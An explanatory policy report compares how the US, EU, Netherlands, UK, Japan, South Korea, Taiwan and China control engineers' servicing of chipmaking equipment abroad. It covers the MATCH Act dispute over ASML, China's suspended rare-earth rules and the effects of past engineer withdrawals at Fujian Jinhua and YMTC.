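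Under Taiwan's National Security Act, stealing trade secrets involving core technologies for use abroad normally carries five to 12 years in prison. Prosecutors brought the first case under these provisions in August 2025, against three engineers accused of taking information about TSMC's 2-nanometre process. They sought up to 14 years for the main defendant. The alleged beneficiary was Tokyo Electron, a Japanese supplier, so the law protects Taiwan's industry against companies from friendly countries as well as from China. In a 2017 case, prosecutors used the ordinary Trade Secrets Act to charge a former TSMC engineer with sharing information with the Shanghai chipmaker Huali.

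The recruitment rules are easiest to evade when the engineer stays in Taiwan. CSIS cites an August 2024 report by the Taiwanese research institute DSET, which found that engineers in Taiwan were working remotely for the Chinese company Bitmain, helping it design AI chips. Travel restrictions could not have stopped them. A Chinese employer with no office in Taiwan is also hard to raid or fine. A Taiwanese engineer who has already moved to Shanghai may also answer an advertisement there without involving any business in Taiwan.

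Taiwan's approach can cover work that ordinary export controls miss, because the government does not have to show that anything crossed a border. However, it would be a poor model for restricting a company like ASML, because the recruitment rules target foreign employers that hire engineers away from Taiwan, while ASML's engineers go to China for their existing employer.

### Does British law follow engineers abroad?

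Great Britain kept the EU's older dual-use regulation after Brexit and has since amended it. Northern Ireland applies the current EU regulation. The Export Control Act 2002 and the Export Control Order 2008 add national rules, including one on technical assistance.

At the end of 2024, a person in the UK needed a licence to give technical assistance for anything they knew was intended for weapons of mass destruction. They also needed one if the government had told them that it was or might be intended for that use. The requirement covered British nationals and UK-incorporated companies even when they gave the assistance from abroad. It therefore applied to a British engineer who had settled in Shanghai, although living there would have put her outside the EU's rule on technical assistance.

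The UK also has a military end-use control, which it widened on 19 May 2022 to cover unlisted items intended for the armed forces, police or security services of certain countries, or for anyone acting on their behalf. The government applies the wider test by sending the exporter a notice. The 2022 change also added China to the countries covered, which removed the doubt that remains in EU law about whether the 1989 arms embargo on China triggers this kind of control.

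The military control applies to exports of goods, software and technology, but not to labour. For example, a British company might sell vacuum pumps, which chip factories use to keep air out of their machines, to a Chinese customer that makes chips for the army. The government could require a licence to export a replacement pump, but it could not use the same control to stop an engineer from repairing the old one with parts already on site.

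In April 2024 the UK also added some chip technologies to its national list, including those for gate-all-around transistors. This affects companies that send the know-how abroad, whatever their customer does with it. To restrict the repair, ministers would probably need a new order under the 2002 act. They might not need a new act of Parliament, because the 2002 act already gives them a general power to control technical assistance outside the UK.

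### What did China forbid its own citizens to do?

On 9 October 2025 China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) issued Announcement 62, on rare-earth technology. Rare earths are a group of metals that manufacturers use in strong magnets and other components. China dominates their processing, much as a few American, Dutch and Japanese companies dominate chipmaking machines. The official text, MOFCOM's *公布对稀土相关技术实施出口管制的决定* (2025), controls foreign access to its expertise in three ways:

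- It lists technology for mining, separating and smelting rare earths, making magnets and recycling. The list expressly includes know-how for assembling, adjusting, maintaining, repairing and upgrading production lines.
- It has a catch-all. An exporter needs a licence for any unlisted goods, technology or services if it knows that they will be used in such activities abroad or substantially contribute to them.
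- It forbids Chinese citizens and organisations to give "any substantial help and support" to those activities abroad without permission.

China's catch-all follows the same logic as American controls on chip factories, but explicitly covers services. China's Export Control Law of 2020 made this easier because its definition of controlled items includes services, unlike the definition in the EAR.

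China also defines exporters broadly, to include Chinese citizens and organisations and anyone located in China, whatever their nationality. This closely resembles the American definition of a US person. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs likewise compares the ban on help by Chinese nationals with BIS's rules.

Under Announcement 62, technology can be exported through teaching, consulting, joint research or employment. Individuals applying for a licence would have to describe their education, their career and the technology they have mastered. If a company in China wanted to share controlled technology with a foreign employee there, it would have to give the government details of the employee's passport and work visa. If the employee travelled to a third country while the licence was valid, the company would have to apply again.

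The table shows how the rule would apply to some typical cases if it were in force.

| Person and work | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| A Chinese citizen adjusts a rare-earth separation line in Malaysia for an Australian employer | Yes |
| A German engineer in Shanghai knowingly advises a magnet factory in Estonia by video | Yes, if her advice substantially contributes to production, because she is in China |
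| The same engineer gives the advice from Germany, using only German know-how | No |
| A Chinese citizen manages the Estonian factory's payroll | Unclear, because the announcement does not define "substantial" |

Unlike the American chip notice, China's rule has no exception for citizens who work for companies from friendly countries. It also doesn't require a connection to weapons, because the Export Control Law allows controls that protect "national security and interests". China could therefore restrict help to a foreign industry much more openly than BIS could.

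Under a companion measure, Announcement 61, a foreign company would need China's permission to export certain foreign-made products if listed Chinese rare-earth materials made up at least 0.1 per cent of their value. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), a translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, sets out this threshold, which works like the American de minimis rule but is far below its usual 25 per cent.

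Under Announcement 61, China would also decide case by case whether to allow exports for making logic chips at 14 nanometres and below, memory chips with at least 256 layers, or the equipment and materials used to produce them, according to ChemRadar's *China Imposes a Series of Rare Earth Export Controls* (2025). Foreign toolmakers could therefore have needed Chinese approval for components in the same machines covered by US restrictions on exports to China.

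China suspended Announcement 62 on 7 November 2025, according to ChemRadar's *Announcement No. 62 of 2025 of the Ministry of Commerce* (2025). It had been in force for about four weeks. The 0.1 per cent rule, due to start on 1 December, never took effect. The suspension was part of a wider deal that followed a meeting between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump in South Korea. The suspension was originally due to run until 10 November 2026, according to *中国レアアース輸出管理の新たな動向* (2026) by JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency.

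On 9 November 2026 China extended the pause to 10 January 2027 (AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026)). According to Makhana Mornings' *China extends a limited export-control pause to January 10* (2026), the extension covers both announcements but leaves separate controls on minerals and technology in place. For example, China banned exports of some rare-earth processing technology in December 2023. Unless China extends the suspension again or repeals the rules, the restriction on its citizens' work will return without new legislation.

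The restriction has been in force for so short a time that there is little evidence of how strictly China would apply it. China would find it difficult to enforce against a citizen who has settled abroad, but it could refuse to renew her passport or arrest her if she returned to visit her family. A company that depended on Chinese materials might also take her off the restricted work to protect its supply.

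### Could the allies use the powers they already have?

CSIS argues that most allies could restrict their citizens' work for advanced Chinese chip factories without changing their export control laws, but they would have to accept the American view that this work can contribute to weapons of mass destruction. CSIS calls their refusal a political choice. It reports that after Russia invaded Ukraine, allied officials similarly used existing powers to impose restrictions they had thought would need new legislation.

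The case for restricting services under existing law is strongest for Japan, which can control service transactions without classifying a chip factory as a weapons programme. The UK also has a broad statute but would probably need a new order. The case is weaker in the EU because its rules seem to require evidence about the particular machine or factory. South Korea can already control listed know-how that its nationals pass on abroad, but banning repairs that convey no know-how would be a much larger step. Taiwan's export law had no services controls to reinterpret.

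The restrictions on Russia show that governments can find powers they can use when they want to act. They are weaker evidence of whether judges would accept a weapons rationale for restricting repairs at a civilian factory, since Russia was openly at war and the EU relied on sanctions. Retaliation is also a greater concern with China, which buys far more equipment from these countries than Russia did and has shown that it can restrict materials they need.

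### How do the countries compare?

The dates in the table show when each description applies. For China, the last two columns include the suspended rare-earth rules.

| Country and date | Main law | Catch-all | Services or only technology? | Does it follow nationals abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, August 2026 | Export Control Reform Act and the EAR | Weapons, military intelligence and advanced chip production, among others | Both. US persons need a licence for some servicing at advanced chip factories. | Yes, but the chip notice exempts Americans at companies from partner countries |
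| EU, November 2025 | Regulation 2021/821 | Weapons of mass destruction, some military uses and cyber-surveillance | Both, but services only for weapons and certain military uses | Only if they live in the EU or give help from it |
| Netherlands, November 2025 | EU regulation, Strategic Services Act and national equipment list | Same as the EU | Both, but services only for weapons and certain military uses | Yes, for its national bans on weapons-related help |
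| Japan, October 2025 | Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act | Weapons of mass destruction and conventional weapons | Mainly technology, including training and advice. A separate power over services exists. | Mostly follows residence |
| South Korea, March 2025 | Foreign Trade Act and industrial technology act | Weapons of mass destruction | Mainly technology. Services only for weapons of mass destruction. | Yes, for transfers of listed technology |
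| Taiwan, June 2025 | Foreign Trade Act, National Security Act and law on mainland relations | Weapons of mass destruction | Technology, with separate limits on recruitment and travel | Partly, through rules on secrets and travel to China |
| United Kingdom, December 2024 | Export Control Act 2002, Export Control Order 2008 and retained EU regulation | Weapons of mass destruction and military uses, including in China | Both, but services only for weapons of mass destruction | Yes, for help with weapons of mass destruction |
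| China, November 2026 | Export Control Law and dual-use regulations | Any use that endangers national security or interests | Both | Yes, under the rare-earth rules suspended until 10 January 2027 |

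## How far do governments coordinate their controls on services?

The United States, the Netherlands and Japan have matched many of their controls on advanced chipmaking machines, but they have published no agreement on repairing those machines or advising the factories that use them. The US government asked its allies in 2024 to stop some of this work, and by December 2026 Congress was preparing to restrict it without their consent.

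### Why is there no international rule on servicing?

The main international system for export controls is the Wassenaar Arrangement, which governments created after the Cold War. It has 42 members, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). The United States, the Netherlands, Japan and Russia belong. Members keep one list of dual-use products and another of weapons and other military products. They agree to require export licences for everything on both lists and to share information about exports, as CSIS explained in its 2023 study of the chip equipment deal.

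The founding documents of the Wassenaar Arrangement make each decision to approve or refuse an export "the sole responsibility of each Participating State". Two members can therefore have the same machine on their control lists, and one can approve sales to Chinese buyers that the other refuses.

This system does not cover servicing well because the dual-use list describes goods, software and technology, and a repair that passes on no know-how is none of these. Members could in theory agree on broader controls, but every change needs consensus. CSIS reported in early 2023 that Russia, which was under heavy export controls after invading Ukraine, had made clear it would veto any reform of the list.

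The consensus rule has also kept the list out of date for machines. In 2023 the list covered lithography tools that used light with a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres or could print features of 45 nanometres or less. Immersion DUV machines met neither test, because they use light of exactly 193 nanometres and the Wassenaar formula gives a typical one a smallest feature of about 50 nanometres. The formula in the Dutch order of 2023 gives about 36 nanometres for the same machine.

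That order is an example of how governments now get around the veto. A small group reaches an understanding, and each member then adopts similar controls under its own law. Governments outside the group can't block this, but they can join later. In November 2025, for example, the EU put the more precise immersion machines on its common list, so all 27 member states must now require licences to export them. But the group has no common text, and each country can only match what its own law allows. The Netherlands and Japan have therefore controlled goods, parts, software and know-how much more than labour.

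### What did the three countries agree in 2023?

When the United States restricted its own toolmakers in October 2022, it had consulted its allies but had no deal with them. According to CSIS, it moved first because Chinese companies were buying machines as fast as they could, and because American officials wanted to show they would not ask allies to bear costs that the United States refused to bear itself.

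The danger was "backfilling", in which foreign companies sell China the machines that American companies no longer can. CSIS estimated that China would probably need decades to replace the American equipment on its own, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help.

The three governments reached a deal in late January 2023. Some officials preferred to call it an "understanding", and none of the governments published its terms, probably to make Chinese retaliation less likely. What CSIS could establish about the contents varies in strength:

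- People with knowledge of the deal confirmed that it restricted exports of advanced lithography machines to China and included a promise to prevent backfilling.
- CSIS inferred that the lithography restrictions covered immersion DUV machines, and probably related components.
- CSIS thought the deal might also restrict consulting that passed on knowledge about the machines, but called this more speculative.

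The terms that CSIS considered likely do not include repairs, although a US advisory body had already raised them. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended that the three countries presumptively deny exports of the most advanced lithography machines to China, partly because this would limit Chinese companies' ability "to repair or replace existing equipment".

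The published commitments came later, in national rules. In March 2023 the Dutch trade minister told parliament that the government would restrict some immersion machines. The Japan Times (2023) reported that Japan's trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, responded that his government would consider measures "in light of developments in the Netherlands". Japan announced its own controls on 31 March. Nishimura said they were meant to stop Japanese technology "from being diverted for military use", according to The Washington Times (2023).

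Japan's controls do not single out China, partly as a matter of principle. A Japanese official told Reuters of "an odd discomfort" with the American approach and said that governments only needed to "control the item", Verdict reported. This makes controls on servicing harder to coordinate, because governments can list a machine without naming any country but must specify where the work happens to ban repairs at advanced Chinese factories.

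The three governments may cooperate more than their published rules suggest. CSIS pointed out that the Dutch government could start presuming denial for certain applications without announcing it. Such a policy could stop a shipment of parts, but not a repair that needs no licence under Dutch law.

### What happened when Washington asked allies to stop repairs?

On 27 March 2024 Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, said publicly that the United States was pressing allies to stop their companies from servicing certain advanced tools in China under contracts that predated the 2023 update to the American rules. He expected to succeed, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Pushing Allies to Stop Servicing Advanced Chip Tools in China*.

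Estevez saw "no point" in restricting routine servicing that Chinese companies could do themselves, and said BIS was concentrating on more complicated work involving key components. The June 2026 draft of the MATCH Act is far broader and would require a licence for "all servicing" at key factories. When a reporter asked whether allies had the legal power to restrict servicing, Estevez said only that the governments were working through the question.

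The request had at most a partial effect. In September 2024 the Dutch government extended its licence requirement to older immersion machines, along with their special parts and some software, but announced no requirement for labour. In June 2025 the Dutch were still allowing service and repair in China, according to van Gerven (2025), in *US pushes Netherlands, others to tighten export curbs*.

In December 2024, BIS gave allies another reason to match its controls on machines. Its new direct product rules exempted exports from partner countries and from countries with equivalent equipment controls. But neither this exemption nor the 2023 exclusion for Americans who work at allied toolmakers depended on whether a country restricted repairs. An ally could therefore keep both benefits while letting its engineers continue repairs, unless it had privately promised otherwise.

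The US tone had hardened by mid-2025, when Jeffrey Kessler, Estevez's successor, told a congressional hearing that other countries must not "undermine US export controls by backfilling". He threatened unilateral action if countries including the Netherlands and Japan did not cooperate. He did not say which gaps he meant, but Van Gerven suggested that servicing was one possibility.

Even under President Biden, some members of Congress wanted Japan to go further than the United States had. A letter from the House Select Committee on China implied that Japan should restrict equipment for "mature" chips in the 50 to 180 nanometre range, according to Domino Theory, a Taiwan-based news site. American controls at the time expressly targeted only advanced chips.

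### Where do the rules match?

The table compares US rules as of August 2026 with the Dutch rules of November 2025 and the Japanese rules of October 2025. It leaves out any secret licensing policies.

| What the control covers | Do the rules match? | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, the most advanced lithography tools | Closely | Very little. The Netherlands stopped licensing exports of them to China in 2019. |
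| Newer immersion machines and other advanced tools | Mostly | BIS generally presumes denial for Chinese-owned factories. The Dutch government promises to judge each application. |
| Parts and software | Partly | The Dutch list covers special parts and some software. The US factory rule also covers ordinary parts under US jurisdiction. |
| Training and know-how | Partly | Japan controls listed know-how even if an engineer explains it in person. EU law generally does not. |
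| Older immersion machines | Only on the need for a licence | The Dutch government may approve sales. The MATCH Act would press it to refuse them across China. |
| Repairs and advice | No | Many US persons need a licence to service machines at advanced factories. The allies control such work mainly when it has a link to weapons. |
| Everything supplied to an advanced factory | No | The US rule depends on the factory. Dutch and Japanese equipment controls depend on the product. |

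The last two differences reinforce each other. The US government treats an advanced Chinese factory as a place that Americans should not help, so it makes sense to restrict repairs there as well as simple parts such as vacuum hoses. The Dutch and Japanese governments treat certain machines as sensitive, and their rules give them much less control over such a machine once it has lawfully left the country.

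### What do American officials say is unfair?

An American toolmaker generally needs a licence to supply or service machines at an advanced Chinese-owned factory, and BIS will probably refuse it. A Dutch or Japanese competitor may be able to do similar work freely. In that case, the American company loses the customer and the factory still gets its repair. This makes Kessler's complaint about backfilling easy to understand, and the complaint applies to services at least as well as to machines.

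The MATCH Act's Senate sponsors, the Republican Pete Ricketts and the Democrat Andy Kim, want allies to align their controls by banning sales and servicing, according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026). An indictment over Nvidia chip smuggling, unsealed on 8 December, added to concern in Congress that China was evading existing controls.

Some critics of the bill accept its purpose. IO+ reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, called the bill too broad and in need of amendments, but expected enough political support for continued limits on advanced chip technology. A compromise in Washington might therefore change how much servicing the bill covers without removing servicing entirely.

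### Why do the Dutch object?

The Dutch government's first objection is that the bill reaches beyond American borders, which it calls "unacceptable". It says that the Netherlands must set its own export policy. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November 2026 that opposing the bill was "a matter of national interest", according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). He said his priority was to get it out of the defence bill, because its inclusion there made it much more likely to pass soon.

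The government also argues that the bill is unnecessary. In early December the prime minister, Rob Jetten, pointed to the "existing rules and agreements already in place", ABC News reported. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, similarly called European controls "effective" and said there was "no leakage", according to Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026).

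These claims are more convincing for machines than for services. "Leakage" means that controlled products reach buyers who should not have them. NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026) reports that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, alleged in June that one of ASML's most sophisticated machines had reached China, which ASML denied. A Dutch engineer who repairs a machine at an advanced Chinese factory generally needs no licence, so her work is not leakage. European officials can therefore truthfully say that companies follow the rules, even when American officials object to what those rules allow.

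ASML earned 33 per cent of its 32.7 billion euros of revenue in China in 2025. Its chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, warned that a full ban on servicing there could cut revenue by 14 to 15 per cent and operating income by 16 to 17 per cent, IO+ reported. The investment research firm Morningstar estimated that 5 to 7 billion euros of Chinese business was at risk but thought ASML could redirect most of the demand elsewhere. Redirecting demand is easier for new machines than for repairs, because the machines ASML has already delivered will stay in China.

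Sjoerdsma also accused the United States of a double standard, because it still allowed some advanced AI chips to go to China while demanding tighter controls from others. "That doesn't add up," he said, according to Ma (2026), in *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*, an article in the state-run Chinese newspaper Global Times. He had a point, since the Trump administration had let Nvidia resume exports of some high-end chips in return for a 25 per cent fee, as noted in the Centre for European Reform's *US-China tech rivalry*. But the objection would be much weaker if Congress passed the whole defence bill text, which Stan reports would also stop Chinese companies from getting the most powerful AI chips under licence.

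### Who supports the Dutch, and what could they do?

At a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November 2026, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch position. "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed," Šefčovič said afterwards. Several ministers raised the matter with the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, who joined by video, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), relaying a Politico report.

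Germany has its own reasons to object. Two important ASML suppliers, Zeiss and Trumpf, are German, and the MATCH Act drafts count components as equipment. Germany could therefore become a supplier country that has to adopt matching controls itself, rather than leaving them to the Netherlands.

In Paris on 2 December, President Emmanuel Macron said that Europe "must show solidarity" when a member state comes under economic pressure, although he did not name the United States. Jetten, speaking beside him, promised to raise the bill with the Americans at the G20 summit in Miami (Chen, 2026, *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’*).

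The Dutch government has said it would first ask Washington not to enforce the MATCH Act if it became law. It would also work with the EU to limit the damage, possibly with countermeasures, Ma wrote, citing Reuters. The Hague Insider's *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation* (2026) described similar preparations in Brussels. The EU's blocking statute and anti-coercion instrument are the obvious legal tools, but both need support from other European governments. The French trade minister, Nicolas Forissier, was more cautious than the headlines suggested, saying that ministers would see what Congress decided.

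The request not to enforce the law may be more realistic than it sounds, because the June draft gives American officials some discretion to decide whether an ally's rules are close enough.

### What is Japan's position?

Japan has as much reason to care about the MATCH Act as the Netherlands. IO+ noted that the bill could affect Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron. The Japanese government's view of the bill is harder to determine than the Dutch government's, and the governments that backed Sjoerdsma in November were all European.

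Japan's earlier record suggests that it prefers quiet cooperation. In January 2023 Nishimura promised strict controls "grounded in international cooperation", according to the South China Morning Post's *Japanese official signals that Tokyo will join US in chip ban*. Japan then waited for the Dutch announcement before publishing its own. Japan has also kept talking to Beijing. In September 2025 Japanese and Chinese officials held an export control dialogue in Tokyo, and METI said the two countries would try to ensure that their controls did not impede normal trade, WorldECR (2025) reported.

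In September 2026 China began demanding cash deposits of up to 99.2 per cent on imports of Japanese dichlorosilane, a chemical that chip factories use to lay down thin films. According to *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports* (Chan and Yamaguchi, 2026), the deposits were officially a provisional measure in an anti-dumping case. They came during a long dispute that began when Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested that Japan might intervene militarily if China attacked Taiwan. The deposits show what Japan might face if it banned servicing too, although they were not a punishment for chip controls.

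### How might China respond?

China's commerce ministry warned in April 2026 that it would take "necessary measures" to protect Chinese companies if the MATCH Act became law. On 7 April the State Council, China's cabinet, issued regulations that allow countermeasures against foreign laws that apply unlawfully outside their own territory. *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), published by People's Daily Online, the website of the Communist Party's newspaper, linked those regulations to the dispute.

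ASML could then face penalties whichever law it followed. If it stopped servicing Chinese factories because of an American order, it would be exposed to China's blocking rules, as IO+ noted. If it continued, it would risk losing American parts. In a parliamentary question that 1848 published, Dutch members of parliament also asked their government what a possible Chinese "Malicious Entity List" would mean for Dutch companies.

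A Dutch restriction might be legally safer for ASML than an American one with the same effect, because China could hardly call it extraterritorial for the Netherlands to regulate a Dutch company. A Dutch rule agreed with the United States would spare ASML from choosing between American and Chinese law, but it would direct China's anger at the Dutch government. China protested against the Dutch controls of 2023, and it could still retaliate against a new rule.

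Beijing has also tried diplomacy. On 25 November 2026, during a visit by the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, China and the Netherlands issued a declaration reaffirming their own dialogue on export controls, according to Ma. During the visit, Berendsen opposed unilateral measures with extraterritorial effects, a position his hosts shared.

### Do threats make allies more likely to agree?

The record since 2022 gives some support to both sides. The first American controls were unilateral, and a deal with allies followed in less than four months. But the United States seems to have led by example more than it coerced its allies, since those controls mainly restricted American companies and CSIS credited the deal partly to the Biden administration's respect for its allies' wish for secrecy.

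The history of the older immersion machines is better evidence that pressure can work. In October 2023 BIS claimed control over some of ASML's machines that Dutch law did not yet cover, and the Dutch government later copied the restriction, as van Gerven noted. Copying it helped the Dutch government regain the decision on each sale, because the American provision does not apply once the exporting country has listed the machine.

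Pressure has achieved much less on servicing. Neither Estevez's request in 2024 nor Kessler's threat in June 2025 produced a published restriction on labour, and the Dutch changes in November 2025 mostly moved existing equipment controls to the EU list. One likely reason is that the Dutch could list a machine under existing powers, whereas a general licence requirement for repairs would raise difficult questions under EU law.

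Sjoerdsma argues that threats also do harm. After talks in Washington in June 2026, he said that "Export control simply works best when countries cooperate out of conviction" and that coercion made voluntary cooperation very difficult, NL Times reported. Events that autumn partly support his view. A disagreement that officials had mostly handled in private became a public question of sovereignty, which makes it politically damaging for any Dutch minister to give way.

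However, the same pressure may have prompted offers to talk. Šefčovič said the EU was ready to deepen coordination "on an equal footing", and Jetten said he wanted "a common solution". They might have made these offers without the bill, and neither promised to restrict repairs.

Some allies could miss the deadline in the defence bill text even if they wanted to meet it. The text would give every supplier country 150 days, or about five months, to match controls that include servicing. After the January 2023 understanding, Japan took almost six months to bring its controls into force and the Netherlands took about seven, even though both governments were willing and were mostly controlling goods.

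The Centre for European Reform recommends that European governments reject the unilateral approach but negotiate a deal with Washington, since Europe has become more united and more hawkish on China. A practical starting point would be the distinction Estevez drew in 2024, when he most wanted to stop repairs involving key components. Many of those components already need a Dutch licence, so the Dutch government could agree to refuse licences for named factories without claiming any new power over its engineers. Calibration, diagnosis and advice would continue, and American officials would have to decide whether they could tolerate that.

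## Would ending foreign servicing slow Chinese chipmaking?

Ending foreign servicing would probably slow Chinese production of advanced chips, but the leading arguments for a ban include no estimate of how much or how soon. Foreign engineers have left Chinese chip factories on two notable occasions. In 2018 the memory chip maker Fujian Jinhua stopped production after its suppliers' engineers left, but it had also lost much more than servicing. In October 2022 American engineers left several Chinese factories, and the best documented of those factories has since expanded.

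### What happened at Fujian Jinhua?

Fujian Jinhua had used local government money to build a $6 billion DRAM factory in Jinjiang. The United States added the company to the Entity List, effective 30 October 2018. The US Department of Commerce's *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd (Jinhua)* (2018) cited national security and the economic threat from a factory that probably relied on American technology.

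Applied Materials' staff left on the day of the announcement, according to Bloomberg's *The Chipmaker Caught in U.S. Assault on China’s Tech Ambitions* (2018). KLA and Lam Research also recalled their engineers. ASML pulled out within days and abandoned its work on a second production line. At the time, Jinhua had a pilot line making 5,000 wafers a month and was within months of a deadline to start full production of about 60,000 a month.

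Jinhua had other setbacks at the same time. Deliveries of foreign equipment stopped, and the US Justice Department charged the company with stealing trade secrets. UMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker developing Jinhua's DRAM technology, suspended the project on 31 October. *UMC posts first loss in decade* (Wang 2019) reported that UMC also idled the related equipment at its factory in Taiwan. By early 2019, more than 200 of the roughly 300 engineers UMC had sent to Jinhua had gone home. According to BusinessDay, this left Jinhua without vital experience of running DRAM production.

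Jinhua initially tried to carry on. Silicon UK's *Chinese Chip Giant Fujian Jinhua To Cease DRAM Production After US Ban* cited a Financial Times report that production would halt by March 2019, four or five months after the toolmakers left. The reported cause was a shortage of imported materials, not broken machines. Yicai Global's *US Chip Giant Micron Settles IP Dispute With China's Jinhua* attributes the stoppage to the Entity List and UMC's departure. None of these reports gives a restart date, so it is unclear how long the factory was idle. A US court later cleared Jinhua of the criminal charges, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese chip maker cleared of spying charges*.

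Jinhua is good evidence that the United States can cripple a new factory by removing everything foreign at once. It is much weaker evidence about an established factory, whose staff already know how to make its chips and may have years of experience with the machines.

### What happened when American engineers left in 2022?

YMTC was China's most advanced memory maker when the October 2022 rules came out. Within a week, Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research had begun withdrawing staff or were preparing to, according to Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China’s Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban*. KLA and Lam stopped supporting machines already installed at YMTC and suspended the installation of new ones (Asia Business Daily's *Due to Biden's Export Controls... US Semiconductor Equipment Companies Begin Halting Support*).

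The withdrawals went beyond YMTC. KLA told its staff in China to end sales and service to advanced factories at 11:59 p.m. on 11 October (Roh and Bae, 2022, *KLA to stop chip tool supply to customers in China*, citing Reuters). ASML told its American employees to stop serving any customer in China until further notice, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chip Toolmakers Cut Off China's YMTC*. In a memo seen by the South China Morning Post, ASML said it was still working out which factories the rules affected.

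The legal obstacle for Americans at ASML lasted about 13 months, until BIS exempted them in November 2023. American toolmakers were still subject to the licence requirement in August 2026. In *Protecting the Foundation*, McGuire (2025) told a House subcommittee that the rules caused all US companies to halt on-site and remote maintenance at advanced Chinese factories.

Servicing was again only part of what changed. American toolmakers also stopped delivering equipment for YMTC's advanced memory. The Commerce Department put YMTC on its Unverified List, which restricts a company's purchases of American technology. One person told Bloomberg that YMTC could probably keep some lines running on stockpiled components.

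YMTC did better than that. At the end of 2024 its two factories could process 160,000 wafers a month, and it planned to add 65,000 in 2025, according to TrendForce. By early 2026 it was making more than 10 per cent of the world's NAND memory, according to a source quoted in Jiemian News' *China memory chipmakers expand capacity as prices rebound, supply tightens*.

YMTC might have grown faster without the restrictions. According to a trade report quoted in the online forum thread *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, the company cut its second factory's output from a planned 100,000 wafers a month to between 40,000 and 50,000. This is weak evidence, and the reported cause was undelivered machines, not a lack of repairs.

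The YMTC case suggests that a large Chinese factory can survive for years without American service engineers. It does not show that the factory could do without all foreign engineers, because European and Japanese suppliers could still help. The case is also a poor test of how much chipmakers need foreign support for lithography, because YMTC makes NAND memory. Manufacturers improve NAND mainly by stacking more layers, which depends mostly on etching and deposition machines.

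SMIC South, which has China's largest 7-nanometre production line, is a closer test. McGuire says it is completely cut off from American technology but has used allied machines and maintenance to keep operating, expand and improve its yields (the share of chips that work). He concludes that allied servicing matters a great deal. The same facts also suggest that SMIC has learned to operate without the makers of its American machines. Lithography could be different, because ASML's machines are harder to maintain and have few alternatives.

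### How many machines would a ban affect?

Chinese factories had acquired about 343 ASML immersion machines by early 2026, according to an estimate in *美方欲切断在华DUV维保，荷兰：美国不是ASML的老板* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu. About 270 were from the NXT:1980i series, 28 were newer and about 45 were older. The estimate adds up imports from public data and does not show how many machines still work.

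Other counts are similar. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that Chinese factories are thought to be running more than 300 DUV machines, and that they bought over $13 billion worth between 2024 and early 2026. *Lithography War* (2026), by @lithos_graphein, a pseudonymous engineer who claims 30 years in lithography, puts the number of immersion machines in operation at about 350.

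Many of China's immersion machines are recent. China bought about 90 in 2024, compared with 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022, according to McGuire. This matters for a servicing ban because machines are likely to need fewer major repairs in their first few years.

### What is the case for a ban?

Export controls have mostly restricted new machines, and China already has several hundred older ones. In an April 2026 American Enterprise Institute report, Fedasiuk and Torres argue that China could keep those machines running indefinitely if ASML continues to service them. SMIC has used immersion machines to make 7-nanometre chips by printing the finest layers in several passes. The method is slow and expensive, but it works without the EUV machines that China cannot buy.

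Fedasiuk and Torres estimate what the machines bought in 2024 could produce:

1. ASML shipped 129 immersion machines worldwide that year. Chinese buyers accounted for 70 per cent of sales, so they probably received about 90.
2. Each machine can print at least 275 wafers an hour. Running every hour of the year, it would make about 2.4 million passes.
3. Of the 80-plus lithography steps in a 7-nanometre chip, the dozen or so most critical need two to four passes each.
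4. The 90 machines could therefore support "several million" 7-nanometre wafers a year.

Ninety machines making 2.4 million passes each would make about 217 million passes in total, enough for 2.2 million wafers if each wafer needed 100 passes. This wafer estimate is sensitive to the assumptions. It would be higher if simpler machines printed some of the layers, and lower after allowing for maintenance, breakdowns and time between batches.

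Even a much lower figure would exceed what Huawei needs for AI chips. Fedasiuk and Torres report that Huawei was aiming for 1.6 million logic dies in 2026. If each wafer yielded only ten working dies, Huawei would need 160,000 wafers, or about 7 per cent of the 2.2 million.

If China has this much lithography capacity, a ban that disabled a third of its machines might not reduce its output of AI chips at all, because factories could prioritise those chips on the remaining machines and make fewer phone and car chips. The ban would affect AI chips sooner if the machines lost accuracy as well as working time, or if only a few of them were good enough for 7-nanometre production.

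McGuire makes stronger claims about servicing. He told the subcommittee that without ASML's help China "likely could not continue to operate" its DUV machines. Later in his testimony he said only that restrictions would probably cause China's advanced production to "degrade". The second claim is easier to defend, but he gives no failure rates or timetable for either.

McGuire also proposed a way to restrict foreign engineers without a new law. BIS would issue guidance stating that any Footnote 5 factory had probably acquired equipment illegally or would probably make chips illegally. It would then use General Prohibition 10 to require licences for servicing at those factories. This would stretch the prohibition, which requires knowledge of a violation connected with the item itself.

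The figures in the two documents vary in how much evidence supports them.

| Figure | Measured or assumed? |
|---|---|
| 129 immersion machines shipped worldwide in 2024 | Measured. It comes from ASML's annual report. |
| 70 per cent of those sales went to China | Reported by other researchers and a congressional committee |
| About 90 machines went to China in 2024 | Fedasiuk and Torres calculate it from the first two figures. McGuire cites the committee. |
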